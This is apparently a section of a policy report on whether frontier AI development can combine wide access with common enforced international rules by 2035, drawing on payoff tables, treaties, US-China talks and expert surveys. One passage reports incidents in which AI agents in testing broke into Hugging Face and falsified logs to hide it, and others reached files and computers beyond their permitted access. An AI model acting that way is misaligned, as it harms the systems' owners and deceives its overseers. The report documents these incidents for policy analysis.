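| Both race | 2 | −1 | −4 |
| It restrains, its rival races | 0 | −1.5 | −3 |

Without a shared danger, a country does better by racing whatever its rival does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival holds back, and 2 instead of 0 if the rival races. Both therefore race and get 2 each, when they could have had 3 each by holding back, which is a prisoner's dilemma. If the shared danger adds an expected loss of 3 to racing, restraint is better whatever the rival does, and the two countries hardly need a treaty.

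A treaty matters most between these extremes. With an expected loss of 1.5, each country does best by copying the other. Restraint yields 3 and racing 2.5 if the rival shows restraint, while restraint yields −1.5 and racing −1 if the rival races. A country should then show restraint only if it thinks its rival is more than 50 percent likely to do the same, and inspections could give it that confidence.

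Both governments have to see the danger. If only one of them believed in an expected loss of 3, it would hold back while the other raced. How much a government expects to gain by racing alone also matters. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) argues that a country that built artificial general intelligence would not automatically dominate its rival, because it would still have to turn the technology into wealth and military power at a reasonable cost. If governments believed this, the payoff of 4 for racing alone would shrink, and a smaller shared danger would make restraint worthwhile.

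*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), published by RAND, finds a similar result for the United States and China. Its model starts with a single round in which cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but both countries end up sabotaging each other. The model then adds repeated rounds, pre-emptive strikes and "wonder weapons" that a breakthrough might yield, and each addition makes the competition worse. In repeated rounds, rivals can usually deter cheating by threatening to punish it later, but that threat is weak if a breakthrough could settle the contest before the other side can respond.

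Cooperation becomes possible in the model once Root includes dangers that accumulate and threaten both countries: misuse, AI systems that pursue aims nobody intended, and proliferation. These dangers support cooperation on *non-proliferation*, though, in which the two leaders work to keep the technology from everyone else. CFR's grid classifies this as Regulated Bipolarity. Such a deal would make common rules more likely, but it could easily reduce the chance of Inclusive Governance because dozens of builders would become less likely.

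Root's result is a weak guide to a world of many builders, because the model has only two players and treats the spread of AI as a danger. But the American agenda for talks with China is similar. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent suggested that the two governments could discuss uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Thirty countries could each have a national laboratory and still keep such capabilities from terrorists, as long as no laboratory publishes a model that provides them.

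### What the third, tenth and fiftieth parties add

A third country building advanced AI would complicate an agreement between the United States and China. If the two paused for a year while a laboratory elsewhere, six months behind them, kept its usual pace, that laboratory would end the year six months ahead. They would have to either bring its country into the agreement or stop the laboratory. As long as they control the chip supply, stopping it may well be easier than meeting the country's demands for joining.

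Once ten parties are building advanced AI, some of them are probably small countries that would suffer little of the harm they might cause. Suppose that cutting corners on safety earns a country $1 billion and carries a 1 percent chance of a cyber disaster that costs the world $1 trillion, shared among countries in proportion to the size of their economies. The expected cost to the world is $10 billion. The United States, with about a quarter of the world economy, would bear $2.5 billion of that and should not cut corners. Belmark, with 0.2 percent, would bear $20 million and should go ahead, if it considers only its own interests. This difference disappears for a disaster that could kill everyone, because Belmark's people would lose as much as anyone else.

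Restraint is difficult with fifty parties because each must be confident that the others will also show restraint. In the middle case of the table, a country needed to be more than 50 percent sure of its one rival. If a single racer is enough to make restraint a mistake, the country must be more than 50 percent sure that *all* the others will show restraint. Assuming they decide independently, it must be about 71 percent sure of each country if there are two others, 93 percent if there are nine, and 99 percent if there are forty-nine.

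A treaty can partly solve this problem by taking effect only after every country on a specified list has ratified it. Belmark could then sign without fear of being bound alone. But any country on the list can hold up the treaty for everyone, and a longer list makes delay more likely.

Having many builders also makes agreement easier in one respect. A country racing against forty-nine close competitors has less chance of winning outright than one racing against a single rival, so it has less to gain from racing alone. Smaller builders may also want common rules to protect them from the great powers, which could otherwise set conditions for them one at a time.

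Timing may matter more than numbers. In 2026 Belmark has no frontier laboratory, so it gives up nothing by accepting a limit on training, and it might gladly accept one in return for chips or a share of the profits. By 2032 the same limit could mean closing a laboratory that employs two thousand people and supplies the army. Governments can therefore agree on common rules more easily before capability spreads, provided that the rules allow newcomers to build under the same conditions as everyone else. Rules that shut newcomers out might also be easy to agree on early, but they would make Inclusive Governance impossible.

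### What governments have agreed so far

The table compares the main laws, promises and talks of late 2026 with CFR's standard of common, enforced rules.

| Instrument | Who is bound | To what | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules on general-purpose models | Companies that offer such models in the EU, wherever they are based | To document every model, and to test the most powerful ones, reduce their risks and report serious incidents | Fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
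| California's law on frontier AI | Large frontier developers | To publish safety plans and report critical incidents | Fines of up to $1 million per violation |
| Council of Europe convention on AI | States that ratify it | To keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law | None; states report to one another |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Nobody in law; the companies that signed made promises | To use internal controls and outside auditors | None |
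| US-China dialogue | Nobody in law; the two governments made a political commitment | To discuss risks and benefits, and to set up a channel for reporting incidents | None |
| Paris call on AI safety, November 2026 | Nobody in law; governments, companies and scientific bodies made a declaration | To share incident reports and make safety tests comparable | None |
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue | Nobody | To assess the evidence and to meet | None |

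The EU's AI Act comes closest to common enforceable rules. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information from developers, test their models and order a model off the market. The rules apply to American and Chinese companies that sell in Europe, but a company could avoid them by not selling there. The Act also excludes military uses and most research and testing before a model goes on sale.

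The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened its AI convention to countries outside Europe. The United States signed it in 2024, but China did not. The convention is a formal treaty, but it mainly concerns how public authorities use AI. States can choose how to deal with private companies and can exclude national security entirely, so a country could comply fully while one of its companies trained a dangerous model.

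US federal AI policy relies on voluntary cooperation. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* cites a comparison by the researcher Federico Fusco, who found that the US federal process is voluntary, while California and the EU impose binding duties. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* describes the September agreement between President Trump and technology executives as mainly self-regulation. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, sees a voluntary document from the White House and leading AI companies as a positive step in many ways that leaves other questions about frontier AI unanswered. Londono works for the Cato Institute, which generally favours light regulation.

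Most frontier developers are based in the United States or China, so talks between the two countries could matter more than any of these. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reported in September that the governments would exchange views on risks and benefits, hold the next round of talks in November, and set up a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House calls the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), while Xinhua refers to a dialogue on AI. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) noted that the White House did not say when the channel would start, which incidents would count, or what each side would have to tell the other.

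It is unclear whether the November round took place. Bessent had raised expectations for it, and The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) expected the two sides to share testing methods and create a direct alert channel. The presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November, but five days later Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion piece by Gilad Abiri, still described the next dialogue as due that month. 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from Taiwan's United Daily News, gave the date as 27 November and counted September talks led by Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng as the first round. Even if the second round went ahead, its agenda fell far short of common rules. Abiri proposed that later discussions cover what developers must do before they release a system.

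The Shenzhen summit did produce an understanding on military AI, according to the American side. Bessent told CNBC the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found that neither government had put this in writing. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* pointed out that the Chinese foreign ministry mentioned keeping AI under human control but no limits on military systems. It is unclear whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the overall operation. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, reported that neither side had explained how the arrangement would work.

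Other agreements join countries that already cooperate. In mid-November the United Arab Emirates, the United States and eight other countries signed the San Francisco Declaration, which *AI needs more than market forces to keep it safe* (The National, 2026) says commits them to protecting AI supply chains, software, infrastructure and sensitive technologies. The declaration is closer to RAND's coalition of democracies than to Inclusive Governance, because China is not part of it and it is partly meant to keep technology within a group of partners.

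Across these arrangements, duties are strongest where one authority already governs a territory, as in the EU and California, and weakest where governments would have to bind one another. The number of governments involved does not fully explain the difference, since the US-China dialogue has only two parties and they have not yet said what counts as an incident.

### The incidents of 2026 as a test

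Many people expect a serious accident to change this. In March 2026, Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* argued that rapid progress towards global rules might become politically feasible only in a crisis, when the consequences of doing nothing were too great to ignore. Incidents that came to light in the following months provided an early test of this idea. CFR's respondents could not have taken them into account because the survey had already closed.

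In July, during a safety exercise, nearly 700 AI agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. They tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. In September, Australian prime minister Anthony Albanese confirmed that an OpenAI agent had reached non-public files on a government health statistics website. Anthropic reported that its systems had entered other organisations' computers after a configuration error gave them internet access during testing. Biometric Update notes that all of this happened before the systems reached customers. The UN's scientific panel called the Hugging Face case "one of the clearest real-world warnings yet" of how people could lose control of AI.

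Governments responded mostly with talk and voluntary promises. The United States and China announced their incident channel in late September, and the White House accord came a few days later. In November, governments and companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral backed the Paris call. According to Diario Huarpe's *OpenAI y Microsoft respaldan un pacto global*, the call proposes an international register of incidents and a recorder, like an aircraft's black box, that would log an AI system's instructions, tools and intermediate decisions. It has no sanctions or binding deadlines, and it gives no international authority the power to order a shutdown.

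The Paris call addresses the summer's events most directly, since such a record would have helped investigators in July. The link between those events and the US-China channel is less certain. The incidents may have given the channel a clearer purpose, but CNAS reports that the two presidents had already discussed AI in May and told their officials to set up a channel for further talks. The understanding on military AI also had a precedent in the November 2024 agreement between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that humans must keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

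Other measures from the same months, such as the American chip rule of November, were more about rivalry than accidents. The United States had reacted similarly to an earlier scare, when a report that somebody had bypassed safeguards led it to order in June that foreign users of two Anthropic models be cut off. Alarm can therefore lead a government to restrict foreigners' access instead of negotiating with other governments.

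The summer's events are evidence against a strong version of the accident hypothesis, in which any alarming incident soon produces binding international rules. They are much weaker evidence about the effects of a serious accident. The agents killed nobody, and an Australian review found that the one on the health website had not accessed sensitive personal data. Hugging Face was an American victim of an American company's agents, so the US government had little reason to demand anything from China, and five months is a short time for diplomacy.

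The Chernobyl disaster, a far worse accident in another field, led to two treaties. In April 1986 a Soviet reactor exploded and spread radioactive material across much of Europe. Within five months governments had adopted a treaty that requires countries to notify others of nuclear accidents that could affect them. A treaty on the safety of power stations followed only in 1994, and it relies on countries reviewing one another's reports, without penalties. If AI followed the same timetable, a notification agreement soon after the summer of 2026 would be unsurprising, and a weak safety treaty would arrive in 2034, a year before the date in CFR's survey.

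Agreement could also become harder if an AI agent from the US or China accidentally caused harm in the other country. If a Chinese agent shut down an American hospital, for example, the US government would have to decide within hours whether it was an accident or an attack. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist interviewed by VOA, thinks unauthorised access by an autonomous agent to computers in either country is a likely trigger for the incident channel. But he adds that both governments would first have to require their companies to report serious incidents, and then agree on a threshold for telling each other. The channel might prevent retaliation, but if it failed during a crisis, it could discredit the whole dialogue.

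### Why agreement might still be possible

Loss of control is an unusually good subject for rivals to agree on, because neither side gains when its own AI escapes. Unlike a nuclear warhead in a silo, which threatens the enemy, an AI agent that ignores its instructions may well do its first damage at home. Xi told Trump in Shenzhen that their countries should coordinate on AI safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state media outlet. At the same summit, Trump called AI "almost completely good" but said that people had to watch it and be careful.

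Arms control also shows that hostile governments can agree to binding rules. Almost every country has joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which the United States and the Soviet Union promoted together during the Cold War. But the treaty succeeded by dividing the world into five recognised nuclear powers and everyone else, which makes it a precedent for the two-player cooperation in Root's model. Most countries accepted this division because they had no bomb, did not want their neighbours to have one and gained access to civilian nuclear technology.

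The Chemical Weapons Convention is a better precedent for Inclusive Governance. Dozens of countries have chemical industries that could make such weapons, yet the same ban applies to all members, including the great powers, and international inspectors visit factories. Governments could accept the ban partly because chemical weapons had become much less useful to modern armies. Frontier AI has far greater military and economic potential. The convention is therefore encouraging mainly for narrow rules, such as a ban on releasing models that help people make pathogens, which would require most governments to give up very little.

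Practical obstacles may also be smaller than they seem. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that governments can limit how companies develop and deploy frontier AI in ways that independent auditors can check. Some of the industry might welcome such limits. The Brussels Times reports that executives linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX have called for slower development, though the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to press ahead. Governments would find it easier to impose limits that several leading companies had asked for, even if those companies also hoped to hold back their competitors.

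### Why governments may refuse

The United States currently rejects the kind of agreement CFR's scenario needs. At the Shenzhen summit, Trump said the country opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence. China wants the United Nations to have a central role in AI governance, a position its foreign ministry repeated after the September talks. The two positions leave room for a bilateral deal but very little for a common institution. In July, Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) described the disagreement as growing.

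American officials also treat their technical lead as protection. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent argues that staying ahead is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. A government that believes this will see a rule that slows its own laboratories as a danger. It would put a low value on mutual restraint in the payoff table, however thorough the inspections were.

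China has its own reasons for caution. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official now at CFR, told a panel that China is behind but close enough to believe it can catch up. A limit on training agreed now might keep China behind. McGuire also thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most that US-China relations allow.

The CNAS study shows how one policy can combine cooperation with preparation for conflict. It recommends that Washington create diplomatic channels with China on AI. It also recommends an exercise to test how the United States might stop China from developing artificial general intelligence, and preparations to steal the technology if China gets it first. Each proposal may be sensible alone, but Chinese officials who read the list would have good reason to suspect that an inspector's report might reach people planning sabotage.

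Trade disputes add to the distrust. After the new chip rules, China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that the Shenzhen meeting brought a promise of more cooperation on AI but no major breakthrough. In theory, Washington could trade its chip limits for inspections. But for now it uses them to keep its lead, and giving them up would make it easier for China to build advanced AI.

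Governments' refusals in 2026 are only a moderate guide to what they will accept by 2035. Trump's term ends in January 2029, and Americans will choose a president twice before 2035. A worse accident or a clearer scientific result might also change how governments see the danger. A narrow agreement between the United States and China, on warning each other about incidents and perhaps on some weapons-related risks, therefore seems quite achievable by 2035. Binding and verified rules among all major countries are much less likely, because both rivals would have to give up something they now value, and many other governments would have to believe that the two will keep their word. Extending such rules to a world with dozens of AI builders would also require the United States and China to have a reason to let the newcomers in.

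### Signs of movement

Several meetings will soon show whether governments are going further. The UN General Assembly was due to hold an informal meeting on responsible AI on 15 December 2026, ahead of the Global Dialogue in May 2027. UN Secretary-General António Guterres has asked member states to establish a framework with independent oversight by 2027. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* expected the two presidents to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, and gave 10 January 2027 as the end of their trade truce. Friendly statements from any of these meetings would mean little. The following developments would be better evidence, roughly from the weakest to the strongest:

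- The United States and China publish the same list of incidents that they must report to each other, and say who will answer a call.
- Either country uses the channel to admit an embarrassing accident, since a government that reports only its rival's failures gives nothing up.
- Congress requires frontier developers to report serious incidents, and China adopts a similar duty. Without such laws, neither government could be sure of knowing what it had promised to report.
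- The European Commission fines a leading American developer or takes its model off the market, and Washington does not retaliate. That would suggest that the great powers can tolerate foreign enforcement against their own companies.
- The United States and China let each other's experts, or a neutral body, test a model before release. China has also agreed to an AI dialogue with Australia, according to 聯合新聞網's *大陸澳洲共建AI對話機制 將針對安全、治理和應用交換意見*, and smaller arrangements of this kind could try out the procedure first.
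- Both countries accept inspections of their largest data centres under rules that also allow other countries to build frontier models. Inspections alone would favour Regulated Bipolarity as much as Inclusive Governance.

The estimate should fall if a November round turns out never to have happened, if a channel goes unused after a known cross-border incident, or if new chip restrictions follow every summit. An agreement between the United States and China to stop other countries from training frontier models would be harder to interpret, because it could be the most effective AI treaty yet signed but would rule out Inclusive Governance for as long as it lasted.

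## Using expert surveys to estimate plausibility

Training costs and the record of diplomacy show which way each half of Inclusive Governance is moving, but neither gives a probability for 2035. Expert surveys at least produce numbers. Most respondents to CFR's questionnaire expected little common governance, and respondents were split almost evenly on whether the ability to build frontier AI would spread. Estimating the whole scenario's probability from those answers takes some arithmetic and several assumptions.

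### What CFR asked and how people answered

CFR collected responses from 30 April to 16 June 2026, before most of that summer's AI incidents came to light. It emailed its individual and corporate members and members of the Council of Councils, a network it set up among foreign policy institutes around the world. Of the 362 respondents, 237 answered every section and 119 answered only the first two, which contain the sliders and some questions about possible events. Brandt and Segal do not say how many people CFR invited, so it is hard to tell whether respondents were similar to those who didn't respond.

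The capability question was "how concentrated or diffused do you expect frontier AI capabilities to be?" The governance question had the same form and was about how "coherent or fragmented" international rules would be. Respondents answered each question on a slider from 0 to 100, then rated their confidence on a five-step scale.

Most respondents gave similar answers on governance. The mean coherence score was 32 and the median was 29. More than 80 percent scored coherence below 50, and 52 percent scored it below 30.

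These scores reverse the questionnaire's slider, on which the mean would be 68 and the median 71. The capability scores change direction too. Concentration was at 0 on the slider, but Brandt and Segal treat scores above 50 as predictions of concentration when they compare age groups. Numbers from the charts can therefore be misread without the labels at both ends.

On capability, 54 percent of respondents expected diffusion and 46 percent expected concentration. Only 10 percent gave a score between 40 and 60, so at least 44 percent must have scored above 60, toward diffusion, and at least 36 percent below 40, toward concentration. Moving the dividing line a little would therefore not change the split much. Only answers close to the diffusion end of the slider fit the strict version of Inclusive Governance, and Brandt and Segal do not report in the text how many there were.

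Brandt and Segal suggest in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways* that the two camps hold incompatible views of how AI will develop. One camp expects scaling laws to hold, meaning that more computing power, more data and larger models will keep producing better AI. It therefore expects frontier development to stay expensive. The other expects breakthroughs that make frontier models smaller and cheaper. But the two camps may also have understood "diffused" differently.

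Another item in the questionnaire could help settle this. CFR asked which description best fits the most likely frontier in 2035. The options included dominance by the United States or China, a duopoly of the two far ahead of everyone else, the same duopoly with several near-peer states, and five or more actors at or near the frontier. If many people put the slider at the diffused end and then chose a duopoly, they probably had something much weaker in mind than dozens of frontier builders. The written results do not include the answers to this item.

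They also leave out the stability ranking of the four worlds, so it is unclear where Inclusive Governance ranked. They omit the answers on whether a binding, verified treaty will be in force by 2035 too, though the low coherence scores suggest that few respondents said such a treaty was likely.

### Events that would change the answers

CFR then listed seven events and asked how much each would shift people's estimates if it happened within three years. In the table, a dash means Brandt and Segal's text gives no figure.

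| Event | Effect on who can build frontier AI | Effect on common rules |
|---|---|---|
| An open-source release matches frontier models | Over 65 percent: diffusion | – |
| Global South states share computing power and train frontier-class models | Over 65 percent: diffusion | – |
| A government takes over a leading AI laboratory | Over 60 percent: concentration | – |
| A serious accident or security incident has international repercussions | Over 60 percent: concentration | Over 70 percent: more coherent; 9 percent: minimal effect |
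| Countries adopt a binding international treaty or framework | 43 percent: concentration | Over 70 percent: more coherent |
| The United States and China enter a military conflict or acute crisis | 53 percent: concentration | 53 percent: more fragmented |
| Large protests or political movements oppose AI | 25 percent: diffusion; 22 percent: concentration; 54 percent: minimal effect | 44 percent: more coherent; 35 percent: minimal effect |

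None of the reported majorities expects an event to push the world towards both the wide distribution and the common rules that define Inclusive Governance. An accident would bring common rules closer but leave fewer AI developers, which leads to Regulated Bipolarity. If over 70 percent of respondents expect more coherence after an accident and over 60 percent expect more concentration, at least 30 percent must expect both. An open-source release or a Global South coalition might be exceptions, but only if respondents also thought they would bring governments together.

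The 43 percent who think a treaty would concentrate capability surprised Brandt and Segal. They suggest that these respondents were thinking of nuclear arms control treaties, which aimed to keep the number of nuclear-armed states small. CFR did not specify what the treaty would say, so each respondent had to imagine one. A treaty that guaranteed newcomers the right to build under inspection might have drawn quite different answers. Because 43 percent is less than half, the survey does not show that experts in general expect a treaty to reduce the number of builders.

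A separate question asked who would most likely have driven a binding multilateral framework if one emerged by 2035. More respondents chose a bilateral agreement between the United States and China than any other option. This is another sign that many respondents, when they imagined strong rules, imagined the two leading AI builders writing them. Brandt and Segal consider such an agreement unlikely and say it would leave out most of the world.

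The answers about events are easy to overstate. CFR asked how far a serious accident would change people's estimates if it occurred, not how likely an accident was. Brandt and Segal write in their takeaways that over 70 percent of respondents consider a serious accident "the most likely trigger for change", but a respondent could think that an accident would transform governance and also that none will happen in the next three years.

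### How many people expected both halves

Brandt and Segal report the results for the two sliders separately. To find how many respondents expected Inclusive Governance, a reader would have to work out how many of the 54 percent who expected diffusion also scored coherence at 50 or more, which fewer than 20 percent of respondents did.

Fewer than 20 percent of respondents expected coherent rules, so fewer than 20 percent expected both coherent rules and diffusion. The share who expected both could be zero, because everyone who expected coherent rules might belong to the 46 percent who expected concentration. If the answers to the two questions are unrelated, 54 percent of those who expected coherent rules also expected diffusion. That is about 11 percent of all respondents (0.54 × 20), or about 39 of the 362 people surveyed, out of the roughly 72 who expected coherent rules.

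| Share of those expecting coherent rules who also expect diffusion | Share of all respondents expecting both, at most |
|---|---|
| None | 0 percent |
| 40 percent | 8 percent |
| 54 percent (answers unrelated) | 11 percent |
| 70 percent | 14 percent |
| All | 20 percent |

The answers may well be related, which could make the overlap smaller or larger. If people who expect coherent rules mostly picture a deal between two great powers, or a treaty that limits the number of laboratories, the overlap is below 11 percent. It is above 11 percent if more hopeful people tend to expect both wide access and good rules.

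Mood seems to affect answers in surveys of this kind. *Welcome to 2036* (Aylward, Engelke and colleagues, 2026) describes an Atlantic Council poll of 447 geostrategists and foresight specialists. Of those who expected democracy to decline badly around the world, 77 percent also thought the United Nations would lose influence, compared with 60 percent of those who expected democracy to revive. Some of that link may reflect a real connection between democracies and international institutions. But Kilian and colleagues collected ratings with a similar pattern, in which the ratings of reassuring-sounding conditions rose and fell together.

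Counting the points in the diffused and coherent quarter of the scatterplot that CFR published with the results would give the actual share of experts who expect Inclusive Governance, but Brandt and Segal's text doesn't include that count. Until someone publishes it, 11 percent is a reasonable middle figure, though the written results don't support stating any figure with confidence. The 11 percent also covers only the loose version of the scenario. It would include a respondent who scored diffusion at 55 and coherence at 52, even though that person may have expected a rather muddled world with some shared rules.

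### Why a share of respondents is not a probability

Even an exact count would not give the probability of Inclusive Governance. If every respondent gave diffusion a 51 percent chance and put the slider on the diffused side, 100 percent of them would "expect" diffusion. If they all lowered their estimates to 49 percent and moved the slider to the other side, that share would fall to zero, although each estimate had changed by only two percentage points.

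The same problem affects the joint figure. Suppose 11 percent of respondents expect Inclusive Governance, and each gives it a 60 percent chance. The average probability across all respondents would be about 8 percent if the others each gave it a 2 percent chance, and about 20 percent if they each gave it 15 percent. A scatterplot would show the same points in both cases.

CFR's confidence ratings help a little. Brandt and Segal write that respondents showed "a high degree of epistemic humility", which suggests that many chose the lower confidence levels. People who are unsure of their best estimate should give some probability to the other outcomes, so the average probability of Inclusive Governance could well be higher than the share of people who expect it. But "slightly confident" does not correspond to a specific percentage, and two people can easily mean different things by it.

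A larger study shows how much uncertainty a single best estimate can leave out. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly asks AI scientists, industry leaders and policy researchers for forecasts. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that about half of the variation in these forecasts came from disagreement between experts and about half from the uncertainty that each expert expressed.

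CFR's sliders show only how much respondents disagreed, not how uncertain each one was. The usual formula for the total variance of a group's forecast adds the variance between people's best estimates to the average variance within each person's own forecast. If these two variances were also equal in CFR's survey, the standard deviation of the combined forecast would be about 1.4 times the one visible in the answers. The cluster of governance scores around 30 would then make common rules look less likely than the respondents believed them to be.

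Researchers can confuse shares of respondents with probabilities. One LEAP question asked experts to predict what percentage of the panel would later say that AI had followed a particular path, such as "rapid" progress. The Forecasting Research Institute first reported the answers as probabilities, but changed its wording after a commenter on its *Introducing LEAP* (2025) objected that nobody had asked for probabilities. The corrected report says the average expert thinks 23 percent of panellists will choose the rapid description in 2030. An expert could be certain that progress will be slower and still expect 23 percent of colleagues to choose "rapid".

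### Who answered

CFR's respondents were an unusual group, and Brandt and Segal say they were not trying to represent the general population. Of the 232 respondents who gave information about themselves, 84 percent were based in North America, 5 percent in Europe and 3 percent, or about seven people, in East Asia and the Pacific. Even if all seven were Chinese, they would be a very small sample of opinion from a country whose consent any common rules would need.

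Forecasts can differ a great deal by region. Aylward and colleagues found that 76 percent of the Atlantic Council's respondents from the Global South expected China to be the top economic power by 2036, compared with 54 percent of other respondents. Brandt and Segal give no regional breakdown of the governance answers, but a hypothetical example shows how much region could matter. If 40 percent of CFR's respondents outside North America expected coherent rules, then about 16 percent of those inside must have, to give 20 percent overall. A sample with equal numbers from inside and outside North America would give 28 percent. If the answers were unrelated, the estimate for both halves of the scenario together would then rise from 11 to 15 percent.

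Age mattered for the capability question, and the sample skewed old. Of the respondents who gave their age, 41 percent were 65 or over and only 1 percent were under 35.

| Age group | Number of respondents | Share expecting concentration |
|---|---|---|
| 35 to 49 | 65 | 61 percent |
| 50 to 64 | 64 | 53 percent |
| 65 and over | 95 | 32 percent |

The 29-point gap between the youngest and oldest of these groups is nearly four times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance in who answered. Weighting the three groups equally raises the overall share expecting concentration from 46 to about 49 percent, which leaves only a bare majority expecting diffusion. That majority was already uncertain, because even in a random sample of 362 people, a result of 54 percent would have a margin of error of about five points either way.

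If 51 percent expect diffusion instead of 54, the joint estimate falls only from 11 to 10 percent, assuming the two answers are unrelated. It would be about 8 percent if everyone had answered like the people aged 35 to 49. Both calculations keep the governance share at 20 percent because the text does not break it down by age.

It is unclear why older respondents expected more diffusion. They may have watched earlier technologies, such as computers, become cheap and common. They may also follow AI less closely, or more of them may work in fields where "diffusion" means that many people use a technology. Weighting the age bands equally does not show which group is right, and there is no obvious reason to do it.

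Another difficulty is that the respondents knew more about governance than about AI. Seventy-three percent rated their knowledge of international relations or global governance at 4 or 5 out of 5, but only 39 percent rated their knowledge of technical developments in AI that highly. Their near-consensus on governance therefore deserves somewhat more weight than their split on capability, although foreign policy specialists who mostly live in the same country may share blind spots. On capability, a survey of people who mostly don't work on AI is much weaker evidence than followers' training compute or their results on private tests.

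Expert opinion can also change quickly. The share of the Atlantic Council's respondents who thought no one would use a nuclear weapon in the coming decade rose from 52 to 78 percent in a single year. The share who named climate change as the field where international cooperation would grow most fell from 49 to 19 percent in the two years to the end of 2025. CFR has asked its questions only once, and if it repeats them in 2027, a ten-point change might reflect the AI incidents and summits of late 2026, a different set of respondents, or ordinary shifts in opinion.

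### Forecasts of a treaty

The forecasting website Metaculus asks for probabilities, so its numbers are easier to use. Several of its questions are about AI treaties or agencies. The forecasts below all date from before the incidents and negotiations of 2026, and some come from only about twenty people.

| Date of forecast | What must happen | By 2030 | By 2035 | By 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | The US and China are party to a treaty | 20 percent | 30 percent | 37 percent |
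| January 2025 | The US and China have signed a treaty | 35 percent | 59 percent | 71 percent |
| July 2025 | The US and China are party to a treaty | 19 percent | 30 percent | 40 percent |
| August 2025 | The US and China are party to a treaty | 16 percent | 25 percent | – |

All four forecasts concern a treaty that "controls or monitors AI development". The first comes from Metaculus' *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty*, whose numbers were almost the same nine months later. By August, Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Futures* showed 25 percent for 2035, from 22 forecasters. The 59 percent comes from Metaculus' *Will any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development*, where 19 people forecast whether the US and China would *sign* such a treaty.

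Part of that gap is reasonable, because a government is usually not bound by a treaty it has signed until it ratifies it. In the United States, ratification normally requires two-thirds of the Senate. If both forecasts were right, there would be about an even chance that a treaty signed by 2035 was not yet binding on both countries. But so few people answered that the gap may also come from a handful of optimists. Either way, quoting only the higher figure would make common rules look about twice as likely as quoting only the lower one.

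Questions with easier conditions get even higher numbers, at least for the near future. In late 2024, 69 forecasters on Metaculus' *Will an international AI regulatory agency, like IAEA* (2023) gave a 50 percent chance that governments would establish an international agency like the IAEA to oversee transformative AI before 2030. At about the same time, forecasters gave only a 20 percent chance that the United States and China would be party to a treaty by 2030. The two numbers are compatible if forecasters expected the agency to be weak or to lack one of the great powers. In October 2025, Metaculus put the chance of a new international AI safety organisation with at least three G7 members before 2029 at 40 percent. China is not in the G7, so such an organisation would be little evidence of whether rivals can agree.

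Even the hardest of these questions sets a lower standard than CFR's governance slider, because a treaty could meet it while binding only the United States and China and monitoring AI development without penalizing anyone. The 25 percent forecast for 2035 is still a starting point for a rough estimate, because most routes to common enforced rules include some agreement between those two countries.

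Suppose such a treaty had a 50 percent chance of also binding the other major countries and including real enforcement. That gives a 12.5 percent chance of coherent governance by 2035. Suppose also that capability had a 40 percent chance of having spread in that world, a figure below 50 percent because a treaty might limit the number of builders. Inclusive Governance would then have a 5 percent chance. Both assumptions are guesses. If both were 30 percent, the result would be about 2 percent, and if they were 80 and 50 percent, it would be 10 percent. Rules that arose without a treaty would add a little to these estimates.

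This calculation and the CFR figure of 11 percent do not confirm each other, because one is a probability and the other is a share of people. Together, they make it hard to argue that informed opinion in 2025 and 2026 regarded Inclusive Governance as likely, but they are consistent with the view that it is possible.

### Surveys that bear on one half

Other surveys cover parts of the scenario, but their wording limits what they can add. For *Global Foresight 2036* (2026), the Atlantic Council polled 447 people between 14 November and 5 December 2025. They came from 72 countries, though 231 were American citizens. About three-quarters were men, and a similar proportion were over 50.

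Asked which power would lead in technological innovation in 2036, 47 percent of them named the United States, 44 percent China and 5 percent the European Union. These answers don't necessarily mean that AI development will stay concentrated, because a country can lead while dozens of others also build frontier systems. Of the same respondents, 58 percent thought that by 2036 the world would have artificial general intelligence, which the survey defined as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive abilities at any task. If they are right, the builders in Inclusive Governance would have to keep up with a frontier that advanced, and some of CFR's respondents may have had a much less demanding frontier in mind when they answered "diffused".

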